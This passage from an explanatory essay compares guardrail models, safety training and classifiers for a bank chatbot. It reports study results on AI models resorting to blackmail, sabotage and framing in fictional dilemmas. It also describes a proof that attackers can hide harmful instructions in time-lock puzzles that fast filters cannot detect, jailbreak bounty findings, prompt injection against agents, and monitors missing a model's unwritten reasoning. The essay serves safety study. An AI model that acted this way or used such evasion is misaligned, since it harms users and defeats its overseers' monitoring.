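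The other comparisons have closer ties to vendors. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, done in partnership with NVIDIA, compares guard models from NVIDIA, Meta and others on 7,232 prompts. It gives three datasets equal weight, so the 450 prompts from XSTest count as much as the 5,083 from ToxicChat. Most of the specialized models ran with their developers' instructions, so their definitions of "unsafe" could differ from each other and from those used in the datasets. NVIDIA's instructions for its eight-billion-parameter model list "Unauthorized Advice" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" as unsafe. A question about which party is better for people with mortgages could fall under either category, though most people would call it harmless. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard model is best for every product.

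IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* ranks IBM's own Granite Guardian first, while Harsh and colleagues rank it fifth. Red Hat, which supports NVIDIA's toolkit, published a vendor's test in October 2026. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev decision models with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and latency, but doesn't address whether to choose NVIDIA's guard model or Meta's.

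For a bank, tests based on financial rules would be more useful than any of these rankings. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes some, drawn from the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Two versions of NVIDIA's older Aegis guard model wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the harmless cases on average, compared with 11% to 15% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail. A low false-alarm rate is useful only if the model also catches violations, since a model that never flagged anything would have no false alarms.

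## External rails or safety built in by training

A developer who wants a safer chatbot can rely on the model's training, on rails, or on both.

The case for training is that judging a request takes understanding, and a model that can answer a difficult question can usually see what is wrong with the question better than a small external filter can. A trained model also needs no second call to decide whether to answer, so the training adds no cost or delay to each message. NVIDIA's 2023 test gives this view some support, since GPT-3.5-turbo without rails declined more of the harmful prompts than the less well-trained text-davinci-003 did with an input check.

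The case for rails is that they give the company using a model more control over it. A bank that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it, but it can rewrite a rail the same day, show the rule to an auditor, and keep the rule when it changes models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to guard models in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They train theirs on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so people can read what the guard is supposed to do and revise the list when a new threat appears.

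Rebedea and colleagues want to use both safety training and external rails because they think each covers gaps in the other. This could be wrong, because it requires training and rails to fail on different cases. If both miss the same attacks, the second layer adds little besides cost and false refusals.

### What NVIDIA's safety recipe measured

NVIDIA combines safety training with external rails in a "safety recipe" for open models. Its *Safety for Agentic AI* sets out four steps: test the model, train it further on safety data, deploy it, and run it with NeMo Guardrails. In its post on the recipe, NVIDIA reports improvements of 6% in content safety and 7% in security. NVIDIA thanks 18 people in the post, including Parisien.

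Both figures are in percentage points and come from the training step alone. The content-safety score rose from 88% to 94%, so the share of failures fell by half. The security score rose from 56% to 63% on garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, which attacks a model with many kinds of test prompt, called probes. NVIDIA defines this score as the share of probes on which the model does better than average. A model could therefore score 63% even if most attacks on it succeeded, as long as other models did worse.

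NVIDIA published no score for either the trained or the untrained model with rails. It argues for adding rails because "there is always residual risk" after training. The remaining 6% of failures supports that claim, but the results don't show that rails would catch them.

A fair test of the rails would also need a different judge. NVIDIA used two guard models to decide which responses were unsafe, including its own Nemotron Safety Guard. If a developer used that model as an output rail, it would block the responses it had already marked unsafe, and the part of the score based on its judgments would approach 100% whether or not they were right.

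The test results may also overstate the effect of the training. NVIDIA's list of the recipe's datasets includes the two collections used for the content-safety tests, and it doesn't separate training data from test data. If the model trained on examples from those collections, the gain shows that it learned to handle that kind of example, but a bank needs to know how it will handle requests that nobody thought to include.

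### How far safety training carries over

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied this question. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour, so a developer who trains this way gets a good score on a test that no longer works as a warning sign.

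Training worked better with examples in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These examples matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data and also improved the audit results. Answer quality mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

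Other work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour and found that they could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. This makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour from its safety examples alone.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training fixes for ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best fixes carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, to multi-turn audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Each training run took about half an hour on a single high-end chip. That weakens one of the original arguments for programmable rails, that training in each new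 limit is expensive, but only for developers who can train the model and only for problems already described well enough to measure.

A more pessimistic judgment comes from the same company. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, since their first attempt failed in the same way and their successes concern one family of tests on older models. Some training does carry over to new contexts, but developers still have to try it to find out which training does.

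The bank is in a weaker position than the developer because it sees neither the training data nor most of the audits. It may also alter the model's behaviour by making a change that seems harmless. Most companies give their chatbots their own names, but in one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### The theoretical case against filters

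Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no filter of the kind they study can work on every model, which limits filters as an answer to the uncertainty of training. The filter reads each prompt before an untrusted model does. Its designers can query the model as much as they like during training, but in use the filter does not see the model's internals. It must let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues require this speed because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and would itself need to be aligned.

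The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. Solving the standard version requires a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, so extra machines don't speed it up.

An ordinary request can be worded in many ways. In the proof, an attacker uses the choice of wording to encode a time-lock puzzle whose solution is a harmful instruction. The model has enough time to extract the puzzle, solve it and obey the instruction. A filter that runs significantly faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles have no shortcut, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

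If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a slower filter fails, and no practical amount of computing time fixes this. Letting the filter reword prompts as well as reject them doesn't solve the problem in general either.

Ball and colleagues proved that any model has a counterpart whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from the original's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They grant that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge, so the result applies where harm is hard to see in the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The example matters for banks because a lending plan can be biased without containing an objectionable sentence.

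Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's intelligence and judgment belong together inside the model. Their proof supports only the narrower claim that some models exist that no fast filter can make safe, and they concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. Such a model has to decode wording, solve puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. A customer who asks a bank's chatbot to help with a fraud doesn't hide the request this way, and the theorem sets no limit on how many such requests a filter can catch. The proof rules out a guarantee that fast filters will always work, but it doesn't show how often the worst case occurs.

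Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network. The warning is reasonable, and a milder version of the problem already exists wherever a capable model can understand a disguised request that its filter can't, as the tests of altered jailbreaks showed. Making guard models smaller and faster saves money but tends to widen the gap in ability between model and filter.

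The theorem supports the case for training less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes an untrusted model and shows that filters can't always make it safe, which leaves open whether training can produce a trustworthy one. A developer who hasn't noticed that training failed is in the situation the theorem describes, and still needs some safeguard in front of the model.

### Classifiers for a narrow set of harms

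The best evidence for external filters comes from Anthropic's work on blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only. Sharma and colleagues placed one trained classifier on the model's input and another on its output. The output classifier can stop a reply partway through. They invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a fault that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Showing streamed text before checking it carries much the same risk.

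That early version refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The following figures come from a later version, which covered chemical weapons and was tested with automated attacks instead of human attackers. The model refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 94% of the attempts that the model's own training did not stop. NVIDIA's recipe lacks this separate measurement. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computing costs rose by 23.7%.

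In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that testers could beat the two-classifier design with replies that looked harmless when read without the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together, then cut the computation in stages. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if, on more than five of the eight test questions, it drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

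| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

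The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, if the previous generation added about as much as the version that Sharma and colleagues tested. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

The cost figures are more reliable than the safety ranking. The final system's low rate is based on finding one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rounds of testing also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models. Bounty hunters are not the strongest attackers either, since experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company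 has since met its goal of building an automated method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined, so hours of human testing are becoming a weaker measure of safety.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the bank would refuse 50 of its 100,000 requests, compared with about 2,000 under the 2023 rails. It can't expect a general content filter to match that rate. A narrow classifier refuses so few requests partly because its subject rarely comes up, which gives it few chances to be wrong. Hardly any of the bank's customers write about nerve agents, but many write about theft, debt and stolen cards.

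Adding the probe cut computation to about an eighth of the third system's and made the system rely partly on the main model's internals. A probe applies a simple formula to the numbers that the main model computes as it reads and writes, so it doesn't have to work out the text's meaning from scratch, as a guard model does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate four-billion-parameter model, the size of NVIDIA's 2026 guard models. In Anthropic's system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger external classifier, and the system then uses both results to make the decision.

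Using the probe means partly accepting Ball and colleagues' argument. Their theorem concerns filters that can't see inside the model, whereas the probe uses the main model's own internal representation of a request. It is the best-protected system in the table and adds the least computation, almost none. But it lacks portability, a main attraction of programmable rails. A probe fits one model, so a new model needs a new probe, and a bank that reaches its model over the internet normally can't install one.

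The probe also provides evidence on whether different layers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an external classifier agreed less about which attempts were dangerous than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights using the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. A developer adding a second layer should therefore look for one that works differently from the first, because two guard models trained on similar examples are likely to share many of their mistakes.

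### When the model can act

Most of this evidence concerns models that only produce text. A model that can also send emails, run code or move money places greater demands on both external rails and safety training.

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but not once the models acted through tools. Part of the remedy was to add descriptions of tools to the training conversations, which substantially reduced misbehaviour even though the tools were no use for the requests. Even so, a model's good behaviour in conversation is poor evidence of how it will behave when it uses tools.

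Rails for agents have to check an action before it happens, because a toolkit can withhold a bad reply but can't always recall a payment. The harm may also come from a sequence of steps that each look routine, which is closer to the hard case in the output theorem, where the text doesn't reveal the damage. An agent also reads web pages and documents where outsiders can plant instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and checking only the user's messages would miss them.

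Lindsey reports growing concern that monitors which see only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch less, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

Some checks become easier, though, because a bank transfer has an amount and a destination, while a harmful paragraph can take endless forms. A few lines of code can refuse any transfer above a limit or to an unknown account, however persuasive the conversation that led to it, provided that the agent can't change the code or find another route to the money. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* that NVIDIA itself argued in September 2026 that agents circumvent application-layer guardrails too easily and that enforcement must also happen outside them.
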